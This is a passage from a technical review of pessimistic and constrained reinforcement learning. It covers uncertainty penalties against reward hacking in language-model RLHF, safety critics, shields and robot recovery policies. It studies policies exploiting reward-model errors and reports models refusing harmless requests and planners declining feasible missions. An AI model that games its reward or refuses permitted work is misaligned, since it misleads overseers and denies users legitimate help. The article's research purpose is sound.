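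To measure reward hacking, the researchers used a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. It labelled the training comparisons, and they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 sampled answers, the gold score eventually fell if they ranked answers by the reward models' average score, but not if they used the lowest score or the variance penalty. Final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model.

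With PPO, the two pessimistic formulas reduced reward hacking but did not stop it on their own. Adding a small KL weight of 0.01 stopped it without notably lowering performance. With a single reward model, the KL weight had to be 20 times larger to stop reward hacking, which lowered performance considerably. A moderate uncertainty penalty therefore allowed the policy to move further from the reference model and improve more.

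However, the variance is a rough measure. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five reward models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71% of the true variance. They also note that the reward models in an ensemble can make the same mistake.

A variance penalty can also be more pessimistic than the most pessimistic reward model. Suppose eight of ten models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The average is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56. The table compares the penalised score with a formula that Hahami and colleagues derive for an adversary who can shift probability towards the low scores, at a cost:

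−β · log( average of exp(−r/β) ), with β = 1/(2λ)

| Penalty weight λ | Average − λ · variance | Adversary formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.08 | −0.46 |
| 1 | −1.36 | −1.20 |
| 2 | −3.92 | −1.60 |

At λ = 2, the penalised score is far below −2, the lowest score any model gave. The policy would then prefer an answer that all ten models score at −3, because those scores don't vary. The adversary's formula never gives a value below the lowest score. Its value approaches the average as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches 0. For bell-shaped uncertainty, it equals the variance penalty.

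Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL weight as β, which would remove the need to tune λ, but they ran no experiments. The KL weight of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues would give λ = 50, far above the λ = 0.1 they used in one of their PPO runs.

### One worst case for all answers

All these formulas judge each answer separately. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, instead look for the single reward model in a set that is worst for the policy's answers as a whole. Their method, AdvPO, needs only one trained reward model. The last layer of that model turns each answer into a list of numbers e, called an embedding, and multiplies it by a list of weights to get the score. The uncertainty of the score is

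U = b · √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e )

where M summarises the embeddings in the preference data and b sets the size of the uncertainty set. U is small for answers that resemble the training data. The set contains all lists of weights within a distance b of the learned ones, with M determining how distance is measured.

Suppose the only uncertainty is how much people like long answers, and the learned weight on length could be wrong by 0.5 points per 100 words in either direction. The policy writes one answer 100 words longer than a reference answer and another 100 words shorter. A per-answer penalty subtracts 0.5 points from both, as if people liked length less than the model predicts when judging the long answer and more when judging the short one. A single reward model can't be wrong in both directions at once, so its errors on the two answers cancel and the set-based penalty is zero. If both answers are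 100 words longer than the reference, both methods subtract 0.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues proved the general result. With g as the difference between an answer's embedding and that of its reference answer, the penalties are

per answer: b · average of ‖g‖

set-based: b · ‖average of g‖

For the same policy and the same b, the set-based penalty is never larger than the per-answer penalty, because the length of an average vector is never greater than the average length of the vectors. The set-based penalty is still as large as the per-answer one when all answers shift in the same direction, as they do when a policy learns that longer answers score higher. Per-answer pessimism resembles rectangular planning, but with a separate worst case for each answer instead of each step.

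Zhang and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models to test whether the less conservative objective trains a better model, which the proof does not show. The tasks were dialogue and summarizing Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the answers, and human annotators decided the cases where its verdict was a tie or depended on the order of the answers. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost.

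| Opponent | Dialogue: won – lost | Summaries: won – lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 – 20 | 75 – 18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5 – 25 | 55 – 39 |
| Same uncertainty, per-answer penalty | 36 – 24.5 | 67 – 30 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 – 30.5 | 74 – 17 |

AdvPO beat the per-answer penalty on both tasks, but only AdvPO had reference answers. On summaries, removing the reference answers from AdvPO lowered its performance more than switching to the per-answer method did. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the set-based penalty.

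The reference answers are meant to prevent excessive pessimism. The penalty is zero when the policy's answers match them on average, so if b is far too large, the policy moves towards the references, which is a reasonable fallback if they are good. The size of the set still needs tuning. Zhang and colleagues warn that a large b makes learning too pessimistic and that a small b may leave the true reward outside the set. They tried four sizes and chose one based on the reward on validation prompts and whether uncertainty stayed stable.

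Later work has mostly kept the per-answer approach. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) argues that planning only for the worst-case reward often gives mediocre performance everywhere, so it optimises a mixture of the ordinary and worst-case rewards. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low scores to the policy's answers, much as RAMBO does with its world model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts the penalty only when choosing among finished answers, so the language model doesn't change.

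Two other papers add pessimism to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) subtracts an uncertainty term for each answer, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest reward in an ensemble.

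### When a cautious start makes reward hacking worse

DPO also has a weight β that holds the model close to a reference model. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that a high β was a risky choice before online training against a learned reward, even though it starts the model near familiar behaviour. They tested this with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model.

Sahoo and colleagues trained three copies of a language model with DPO on general preference data, each with a different β. They then trained each copy on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, using the average score of three smaller reward models as the reward. The share of correct final answers, which the training never used, measured true performance. They divided the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, and defined the Goodhart gap as the reward ratio minus the accuracy ratio.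 They measured damage by summing this gap over training wherever it was positive.

| Offline β | Damage | Average disagreement of the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The most conservative copy had nearly five times as much damage as the least conservative one. Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β narrows the range of answers, that the reward models disagree more within this range, and that online training then exploits the reward models' errors faster.

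Only part of this explanation fits the measurements. Disagreement did rise with β, but the entropy of the three copies was almost the same, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative copy gained a little entropy during online training. Its answers were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, although the paper's conclusion attributes the problem to answers outside that data. The appendix includes a calculation meant to prove that a higher β lowers entropy, but the result has the opposite sign.

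The low damage figure of 31.1 may also be partly an artefact of how the gap is calculated. The gap was negative for most of training, and the damage measure counts negative gaps as zero. For the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million. The formula can produce such a number if the copy got no problem right at its first evaluation, because it then divides later accuracy by roughly 0.0000001, which would turn an accuracy of 36% into about 3 million.

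The online KL weight also rose with β, so the copies differed in more than their offline training. Three values would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, and the paper gives no error bars. Sahoo and colleagues fitted a curve and recommend keeping β below about 1.08, but they acknowledge that a curve with three parameters fits three points exactly. They also call for tests on other models and tasks. The result justifies testing the assumption that a conservative start is safer, but it is too weak to be a basis for choosing β.

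### Signs of timidity

A language model can't stand still like a robot, but it could fall back on a stock refusal that the reward models all score alike. Suppose a full answer has a reward of 2 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and a refusal has a reward of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.1. The break-even weight is 1.5 / 0.4 = 3.75. The KL term makes the change gradual, because the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

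reference probability × exp( (r − λU) / β )

If the reference model assigns both answers equal probability and β = 1, the policy chooses the full answer 82% of the time at λ = 0, 50% at λ = 3.75 and 8% at λ = 10.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest experimental evidence. Its reward model predicts a bell curve for each answer instead of a single score, and U measures how much this curve overlaps with those of other answers. Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with three values of the penalty weight λ. At λ = 0 it did about as well as with an ordinary reward model, λ = 10 worked best, and at λ = 50 the policy failed to explore or to learn a stable strategy. That failure could be policy collapse, but it could also be an unstable run, because the paper shows only how performance changed during training.

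The moderate penalty helped. At its best, the model's answers beat GPT-4o's in 54.7% of comparisons, against 49.1% with an ordinary reward model and 50.3% with the lowest of five scores. These figures also lack error bars.

In two examples from Sun and colleagues, the model trained without the penalty was more cautious than the penalised model. When a user asked how to get clothes for free, it lectured about the ethics of taking things without permission, while the penalised model suggested thrift stores and online communities. The models differed in a similar way on a question about drinking alcohol. The reward model had apparently scored cautious answers too highly, and training exploited this error. Refusals can therefore result from reward hacking, and a penalty may reduce them.

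Two chosen examples are not enough to estimate how often this happens. Sahoo and colleagues did not count refusals in their study of Qwen3-14B. Nor does the study establish that accuracy fell, since the gap also widens when accuracy improves more slowly than the reward, and the paper does not list the accuracies. Its online training did not use an uncertainty penalty. To find out whether such a penalty makes a language model too cautious, researchers would have to count refusals of harmless questions at several values of λ.

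## Limiting only the outcomes that are unacceptable

An uncertainty penalty lowers the value of every unfamiliar action, whether the worst it could cause is a stumble or a death. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit only on the outcomes to prevent, and the agent maximises its return within that limit.

### The constrained objective

*CSPO* (2026) gives the standard form. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function to the usual reward function, and the agent has to

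maximise over π: J(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_c(π) is the expected total cost under policy π and d is the limit. A designer can add several costs, each with its own limit. If the cost is 1 when a named harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and the harm ends the episode, the undiscounted J_c(π) is the probability of that harm.

Many algorithms solve this problem through its Lagrangian:

max over π, min over μ ≥ 0: J(π) − μ · ( J_c(π) − d )

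The multiplier μ sets the penalty for each unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current μ and adjusting μ, which rises while the cost is above d and falls while it is below.

This resembles an uncertainty penalty, but the weight μ is determined by the limit and applies only to the outcome being limited, whereas λ is fixed in advance and applies to everything unknown. If an unfamiliar action risks nothing worse than a fall, the agent loses only the reward it would miss by falling.

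### Three actions

In an invented example, a robot chooses between three ways of doing a job. The return for each already accounts for falls from which the robot can recover.

| Action | Return | Irreversible harm | Uncertainty U | Penalised return at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 0% | 0.1 | 3 |
| Bold | 9.4 | 0.1% | 1 | −0.6 |
| Reckless | 12 | 5% | 1.2 | 0 |

With the penalty, the robot chooses the safe action. Replacing the penalty with a 1% limit on irreversible harm rules out the reckless action, so the robot chooses the bold one and earns more than twice as much.

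Tuning λ would not have helped. The robot chooses the reckless action when λ is below about 7.3 and the safe action when it is above that. It never chooses the bold action, because that action is nearly as uncertain as the reckless one, even though it is 50 times less likely to do irreversible harm. Penalizing harm works much better here, since the robot then chooses the bold action at any μ between about 53 and 5,400.

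However, the limit applies to the average risk, so the robot can exceed it on some occasions. If it may choose at random, its best policy is to be reckless 18% of the time and bold otherwise. This raises the return to 9.88 and the average risk to the full 1%. A designer who considers a 5% risk unacceptable on any single occasion has to limit the risk of each decision separately.

A limit of zero would leave only the safe action. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses this limit. Its uncertain model lists every next state that might follow an action, and all of them must be safe, however improbable. This guarantees safety if the list always includes the true next state, but a very inaccurate model is unlikely to help much.

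### Replacing the limit with a large penalty

Designers often subtract a large penalty from the reward for each failure instead of imposing a constraint. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) studied when this gives the same policy as forbidding failure. Their theory covers problems with finitely many states and deterministic transitions. Earlier work had shown that, in such problems, any penalty above some finite threshold gives exactly the same optimal policies as forbidding failure.

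Massiani and colleagues extended this to agents that also get a bonus for entropy. Such an agent gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty rules out failure completely. But with a large enough penalty, the policy gets as close as desired to the constrained one, and an agent that always takes the most probable action never fails.

The threshold depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the size of the entropy bonus. It can also grow exponentially with the time between a fatal mistake and the resulting failure. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for a failure 50 steps away has to be about 194 times larger to have the same effect as the penalty for an immediate failure. Very large penalties can make neural network training unstable.

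The theorem applies when failure is forbidden altogether, in which case no penalty is too high in principle. A penalty can be too high when the limit is above zero. In the three-action example, a penalty of more than 5,400 per harm makes the robot choose the safe action again, although the bold one is well within the 1% limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) found a similar trade-off in experiments, where agents given a larger fixed penalty for failure committed substantially fewer violations but learned the task more slowly.

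Massiani and colleagues also produced an overly cautious robot without using an uncertainty penalty. They trained a simulated hopper with a penalty of 500 for falling and various entropy bonuses. With larger bonuses, training produced two behaviours that withstood disturbances. One was to hop forward, and the other was to stand still and collect only the reward for staying upright.

### When the estimate of harm is pessimistic

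The robot in the three-action example would have to estimate the bold action's 0.1% probability of irreversible harm from data. If it has 100 records of the action, none with such harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability is about 3%. A planner that applies the 1% limit to this bound rejects the bold action, so the robot is as cautious as it was with the penalty. It needs 299 records without irreversible harm to bring the bound below 1%.

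*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested this kind of pessimism by adding an uncertainty penalty with weight κ to the estimated cost. Agents with κ at 0 or 0.1 often broke the limit, while agents with κ = 10 often never learned to earn reward. The paper's method adjusts κ during training, and with it a half-cheetah broke its speed limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes.

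Other methods build the pessimism into a safety critic, a network that estimates how much harm will follow an action. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained one to overestimate the probability of failure. They reversed the sign of the pessimistic part of the CQL loss, so that it raises the estimated harm of the policy's own actions and lowers that of recorded ones. The agent carries out an action only if its estimated probability of failure is at most

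(1 − γ) · ( χ − recent failure rate )

where χ is the limit for a whole episode. With γ = 0.99, χ = 3% and no recent failures, this threshold is 0.03%. If none of 100 sampled actions passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate.

The overestimate also tightens the limit that the policy has to meet during training. Apart from sampling error, the limit becomes

χ − Δ / (1 − γ)

where Δ is the average overestimate of the risk that an action adds. With γ = 0.99, a Δ of only 0.0003 reduces a 3% limit to zero.

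In five simulated robot tasks, the method had up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. A stricter χ reduced failures further but slowed learning. Some failures occurred even at χ = 0, mostly early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate.

A cost estimate made without deliberate pessimism would probably be too low, because an agent that has to reduce its cost favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. This is maximisation bias in reverse. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the critics' estimates in two standard methods with the true costs over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low.

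Gao and colleagues' remedy stores recent states where harm occurred and adds a cost to similar states. This added cost shrinks when the estimates become too high. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) combines conservative cost estimates with optimistic exploration, so the agent seeks out uncertain actions within a bound on cost. Both methods guard against harm without lowering the value of everything unfamiliar.

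### A critic that is cautious in fewer places

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that conservative safety critics raise estimated costs too widely. If every action looks dangerous, the critic gives the policy little information about which direction is safer, and learning stalls. Their uncertain safety critic gives each recorded step its own weight:

log(1 + u) × 2 if the predicted cost is above average, or × 1 if it is not

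The term u measures how much a small change to that record would alter the critic, and it is high where data are scarce. With u = 1, the weight is 1.39 for a dangerous step and 0.69 for an apparently harmless one. With u = 0.01, the weights are about 0.02 and 0.01 respectively, so familiar steps get almost no extra caution. Uncertain but apparently harmless steps still get half the caution of equally uncertain dangerous ones.

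The weight controls a term that, in the published formula, raises the estimated cost of the recorded action relative to random actions. After each update, the method also moves the critic's most uncertain estimates towards its less uncertain estimates for similar records. Without this second step, rewards were similar but costs were higher on every task.

The table gives average reward and cost per episode. In the first four tasks, a simulated car has to reach goals or press buttons among hazards. FetchReach uses a robot arm, and HalfCheetah has a speed limit.

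| Task (cost limit) | Ordinary critic: reward / cost | Conservative critic: reward / cost | Uncertain critic: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1.0) | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5.0) | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5.0) | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 (5.0) | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5.0) | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
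| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The uncertain critic had both a higher reward and a lower cost than the conservative critic on three tasks: CarGoal2, CarButton2 and FetchReach. On the other three, it did better on only one of the two measures. Many of the differences are small relative to the variation between episodes or runs. Bethell and colleagues also report that the uncertain critic cut cost on CarButton1 by nearly 40% relative to an agent with no safety critic, but its cost there was 8% higher than the conservative critic's.

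The less cautious agent did not reliably meet its constraint, as its average cost stayed within the limit on only two of the six tasks. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is clearer. On CarGoal2, Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's map of costs with the true hazards. The error in the map's slopes, which steer the policy, was 0.10 for the uncertain critic, 0.58 for the ordinary one and 1.95 for the conservative one.

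### Shields

A shield is a separate mechanism that blocks any action by the agent that would break a safety rule. Most shields require known transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents one that needs only samples. The method estimates a range for each transition probability and requires the probability of harm to stay below a threshold p even in the worst case within these ranges.

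The shield tracks a violation budget, the probability of harm that the agent may still incur, which starts at p. Suppose the budget is 1% and an action leads with equal probability to a harmless corridor or a dangerous one. The agent can assign the harmless corridor a budget of 0 and the dangerous one a budget of 2%, because the average is 1%. If the lowest achievable risk of crossing the dangerous corridor is 1.8%, this is enough. But if the data are consistent with a 60% chance of ending up there, the dangerous corridor's budget can be at most 1.67%, so the shield blocks the action.

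This applies worst-case planning only to harm. Such a shield would permit the three-step route from the earlier section, because a failed step there loses the prize but does no damage. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy the shield permits is safe if the true probabilities lie within the ranges. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the shield permits policies that earn nearly as much as the best policy that is safe in the worst case.

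The tests covered media streaming, Pac-Man and a grid world with bombs, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With somewhat more, the agent was safer than required but earned less. As the number of samples increased, its rewards approached those of an agent whose shield had full knowledge. An agent whose shield used single best estimates often earned high rewards with few samples, but it frequently broke the safety requirement.

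### Counting the missions a robot declines

A robot that refuses every job satisfies any limit on harm, so a low rate of harm alone doesn't show that a method works well. In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, Iqbal and Kumar (2026) therefore also counted how often damaged robots declined a mission. They simulated four-legged Go2 robots and H1 humanoids with weakened joints, extra loads and slippery feet. In each mission, the robot could take a direct route with three hazards, a mixed route with one, or a long detour with none, or it could decline.

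A route counted as feasible if the robot had succeeded in both trials on every part of it. The planners could choose infeasible routes on at most 10%, 5% or 2% of all missions on average, and Iqbal and Kumar calibrated each planner on 100 robots to meet this limit. The simplest planner learned which route to prefer. Other versions subtracted a fixed penalty for infeasible routes during training. Two other planners predicted outcomes, either for whole routes or for each type of terrain. The table shows the percentage of missions the planners declined.

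| Planner | Go2: 10% limit | 5% | 2% | H1: 10% limit | 5% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned preference | 8.7 | 31.8 | 60.7 | 32.4 | 56.6 | 81.8 |
| Same, penalty of 1 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 43.5 | 24.8 | 44.7 | 77.4 |
| Same, penalty of 10 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 16.1 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 71.5 |
| Predicts route outcomes | 6.5 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 21.4 | 34.9 | 71.5 |
| Predicts terrain outcomes | 6.9 | 7.7 | 11.7 | 22.3 | 36.4 | 59.9 |

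When the limit tightens, a planner that predicts outcomes can switch to the detour, while the preference planner can only require more confidence in its preferred route and decline the mission otherwise. A penalty helped the preference planner, but the best penalty size depended on the limit. For the Go2, a penalty of 10 cut declined missions from 60.7% to 16.1% at the 2% limit but raised them from 8.7% to 14.6% at the 10% limit.

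Some of these refusals were correct, because the percentages include missions with no feasible route. The figures still give a lower bound on how often a planner was too cautious. For the Go2 at the 5% limit, the planner that predicts route outcomes chose a feasible route on about 90% of missions, so at most about 10% had none. The preference planner declined 31.8%, so at least about 22% of all missions were feasible ones that it turned down.

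The limit covers the choice of route but does not bound the rate of falls. Iqbal and Kumar also combined recorded results for single stretches of terrain, and no robot walked a complete route.

### Risk in the tail

A limit on expected cost can allow rare disasters. A policy that always has a cost of 1 has the same expected cost as a policy with a 1% chance of a cost of 100 and no cost otherwise. The average over the worst 1% of outcomes is 1 for the first policy and 100 for the second. This average is called conditional value at risk, and it is the best known of the tail-risk measures, which give extra weight to bad outcomes.

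In *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, Patel and Ruszczyński (2026) use a simple risk measure in which the agent draws N possible next states and plans for the worst of them. Suppose an action leads to a value of 10 with probability 0.9 and to 0 otherwise. Its average value is 9, but the expected value of the worse of two draws is 8.1, and that of the worst of ten is about 3.5. As N grows, the expected value of the worst draw approaches the worst case, which is 0 here.

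This measure is a coherent risk measure. Optimizing any coherent risk measure is equivalent to planning for the worst case over some set of transition probabilities, so aversion to known risks and robustness to model errors can lead to the same policy.

Patel and Ruszczyński tested N = 2 on a simulated underwater robot that collects information and must deliver it before being destroyed. They compared it with an agent that maximises the average and with a fixed threshold rule for when to deliver. "Spread" in the table is the upper semideviation, which averages how far losses exceed the mean loss and counts losses below the mean as zero.

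| Policy | No destruction: mean / spread | 5% per step: mean / spread | 10% per step: mean / spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (N = 1) | 229 / 742 | 127 / 211 | 38 / 122 |
| Worse of two (N = 2) | 220 / 719 | 129 / 186 | 52 / 112 |
| Threshold rule | 62 / 805 | −67 / 212 | −98 / 119 |

The threshold rule greatly reduced the mean reward. Its spread was larger than the average-maximising agent's in one condition and nearly the same in the other two. Because the spread is relative to a much lower mean, the rule's bad outcomes were also worse in absolute terms. Planning for the worse of two draws lowered the mean by 4% when the robot could not be destroyed, but improved both the mean and the spread when it could. Training had represented the risk of destruction only through the discount factor.

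Patel and Ruszczyński describe the threshold rule as conservative. But a higher threshold in their formula makes the robot collect for longer before it delivers, which puts more information at risk. The poor result may therefore come from caution about the wrong thing, and it is weak evidence of how a rule that delivered early would perform.

### Who sets the limit

A limit on risk should state whether it applies to each run or to all runs in a day. If 1,000 robots each take the bold action once a day, a 0.1% risk of irreversible harm per run means one such harm per day on average, and a 1% limit would permit ten. The people who bear the risk may care about the daily total, even though the engineer sees only the rate per run.

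Choosing a limit also implies how much return the agent should give up to avoid one harm. In the three-action example, with random choice allowed, this is about 53 units for any limit between 0.1% and 5%, and 5,400 for any limit between zero and 0.1%. An engineer can calculate these numbers, but patients, bystanders or regulators should also help decide whether avoiding a harm is worth 53 units or 5,400. The answer may also vary between jobs. Iqbal and Kumar suggest stricter limits near people than on a survey, and their outcome planners need only a new calibration to apply a stricter limit.

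The designer also has to express the limit in terms of actual harm, which a threshold on a critic's output may not do. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) points out that the threshold of a traditional safety critic has no straightforward connection to how safe the policy is.

The strongest argument for keeping some general uncertainty penalty is that a constraint covers only the harms someone thought to name. If the designer limits collisions but forgets about chemical spills, the agent has no incentive to avoid a spill unless it reduces the reward. A penalty on everything unfamiliar might have kept the agent away from spills even though the designer never considered them.

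### Harms too rare to count

Even when designers can name a harm, it may be too rare for them to estimate its probability. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials in which the harm never occurs. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' critic learns from failures, so their agent has to fail a few times in training. This is acceptable in a simulator, but not in the real world if the harm is irreversible.

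Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that no number of samples can prove a transition impossible. When they don't know which transitions can occur, they assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If a designer sets this minimum at 1%, the shield may treat a fatal transition with a probability of 0.1% as impossible. A lower minimum is safer but requires more samples before the shield can permit anything.

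Milder trials can sometimes replace dangerous ones. Iqbal and Kumar had each damaged robot make two fairly easy test walks, then used results from other robots to predict how it would cope with hazards. For the Go2, these predictions ranked the likely successes above the likely failures with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four trials on every hazard gave the same score but caused 17.5 falls per robot, compared with 0.05 for the test walks. The method requires other robots to have already attempted the hazards. Even with a good ranking, the predicted probabilities may not be accurate enough to compare with a limit.

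## Letting agents make errors they can undo

In the three-action example, the robot's returns already accounted for falls it could recover from, and the limit applied only to irreversible harm. To set such a limit, a designer has to know which errors the robot can recover from. Many methods also give the agent a recovery policy, a second policy that takes over in a dangerous state and brings the agent back to normal operation.

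### Recoverable states and reversible actions

*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) defines recoverability for systems whose movements are partly random. A state is recoverable if the recovery policy has a probability of at least 1 − ε of keeping the system safe at every step and bringing it into an invariant set by step T. An invariant set is a set of states, such as those where the system is upright, in which a controller can keep the system indefinitely.

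This definition puts no limit on what the recovery may cost. With a cost limit C, the recoverability of a state s under a recovery policy is

P( safe at every step, back in the safe set within T steps, total cost at most C | start in s )

*Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) also takes cost into account when scoring language models that call software tools and have to correct failed calls. The score is the success rate divided by 1 + 0.5C, where C is the cost of a run as a share of the highest cost observed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.9 if its costs are negligible and 0.6 if every run has the highest cost.

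Reversibility is a property of a single action. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) measures it as the probability that the agent returns to its previous state within K steps. A robot can recover from an error without returning to its previous state. For example, a humanoid that stumbles and regains its balance with two quick steps may never return to its exact earlier position.

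Reversible actions can also do harm. In CliffWalking, a grid world that Sorstkins and colleagues used, falling off the cliff loses the agent 100 points and returns it to the starting square. If the agent steps off the cliff from that square, it ends up where it was, so the definition, taken literally, counts the move as perfectly reversible even though it is the worst move in the game.

Recoverability depends on the agent's skill as well as on the environment. *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026) rates each state by the smallest safety margin that will ever occur under one fixed recovery policy, not the best possible one. A better recovery policy can therefore make more states recoverable for the same robot on the same ground. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) builds on this idea by changing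 a driving policy's actions until the car has recovered. It proves that the best such edit recovers from as many states as possible, as fast as possible.

### Why the main policy can stay bold

*Recovery RL* (2020) set out the usual arrangement, in which a task policy learns to maximise reward and a safety critic estimates the risk of each action it proposes. If the risk is too high, a separate recovery policy acts instead. The task policy's reward needs no penalty for uncertainty, because the agent avoids risky actions by switching policies.

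In an invented example, a longer stride earns a robot 50 more per run but makes it stumble in 20% of runs. Recovering from a stumble costs 10, and a fall costs 1,000 in repairs. The net benefit of the longer stride is

50 − 0.2 × [ 10ρ + 1,000(1 − ρ) ]

where ρ is the probability that recovery succeeds.

| Recovery succeeds | Expected cost of stumbling | Net benefit of the longer stride |
|---|---|---|
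| Never | 200 | −150 |
| 70% | 61 | −11 |
| 91% | 20 | 30 |
| 99% | 4 | 46 |

The longer stride is the better choice when recovery succeeds more than about 76% of the time. An uncertainty penalty based only on how unfamiliar the stride is would be the same in all four rows.

### HWC-Loco: worst-case planning for safety only

Lin, Qiao and colleagues (2025) considered worst-case control too conservative for humanoid robots to follow commands well. In *HWC-Loco*, they therefore built a controller that applies the worst case only to the safety constraint and maximises reward under the ordinary training dynamics.

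The controller has three policies. A goal-tracking policy follows speed commands and imitates recorded human movement. A recovery policy trains under strong pushes, sensor noise and abrupt commands, with a constraint that keeps the robot balanced over its feet. The third policy chooses between the other two at each step. It earns the task reward but loses 1 point for every switch and α points if the robot fails.

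The table compares the full controller with the goal-tracking policy alone on simulated stairs and slopes. A higher tracking score means the robot followed its commands more closely.

| Terrain and speed | Goal-tracking alone: success / tracking | With recovery: success / tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes, slow | 99.9% / 1.31 | 100% / 1.22 |
| Stairs, slow | 96.6% / 1.31 | 99.98% / 1.19 |
| Slopes, fast | 98.5% / 1.13 | 100% / 1.12 |
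| Stairs, fast | 72.6% / 1.11 | 84.3% / 1.07 |

On fast stairs, recovery prevented more than a third of the failures and lowered the tracking score by about 4%. On slow stairs, where the robot rarely failed anyway, the score fell by 9%. Recovery helped most after hard shoves, when the success rate rose from 58% to 81%. The real robot also regained its balance after pushes and kicks.

A large penalty α can make the agent too cautious again. With α at 0, 20 or 50, the robot used the goal-tracking policy most of the time and the recovery policy only in rare dangerous situations. At α = 200, training became unstable and the robot behaved too conservatively. Lin and colleagues left a policy trained for the worst case throughout out of their comparison, so their results show that adding recovery helps, but not how much performance such training would have lost.

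### SEVI: switching when the robot is unsure

A risk estimate can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, therefore use a safety critic that estimates both the risk of a violation and its own epistemic uncertainty. The recovery policy takes over if

risk ≥ τ_risk or uncertainty ≥ τ_epi

Both thresholds were set before online training, using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts per task. The recovery policy was trained on demonstrations in which a person steered the robot arm away from a near-failure.

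In one simulated task, the arm removes the middle block from a stack, and in the other it places a nut on a peg. In the third task, a real arm plugs in a USB connector. The table gives the final success rate and the number of unsafe events during training.

| Task | No recovery: success / unsafe | Risk trigger only: success / unsafe | Both triggers: success / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 67% / 270 | 77% / 234 | 81% / 154 |
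| Nut | 52% / 450 | 63% / 360 | 67% / 310 |
| USB | 71% / 56 | 66% / 32 | 83% / 15 |

The second trigger improved both measures on every task, but it can bring back the excessive caution that a recovery policy is meant to avoid. Suppose an unfamiliar way of inserting the connector has a predicted risk of only 0.05 but an uncertainty of 0.5. The uncertainty threshold for this task is 0.45, so the recovery policy takes over. As with MOReL's halt, this happens however high the reward is. The robot also gathers no data on the blocked action, so its uncertainty may never fall.

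There is little sign of this problem in the USB task. In one representative run, the robot needed fewer interventions over time, and after 175 minutes it took 7.6 seconds per insertion, compared with 11.4 seconds for a method that switched based on risk alone. But the robot may have needed fewer interventions either because it had become more skilful or because it had learned to stay with familiar movements. Shithil and Liu did not test whether any of the blocked actions would have been safe and better.

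A designer could reduce excessive caution by letting the robot try an uncertain action when the recovery policy can handle its plausible bad outcomes. This requires a reliable estimate of how often recovery succeeds.

### SafeExplorer: when recovery often fails

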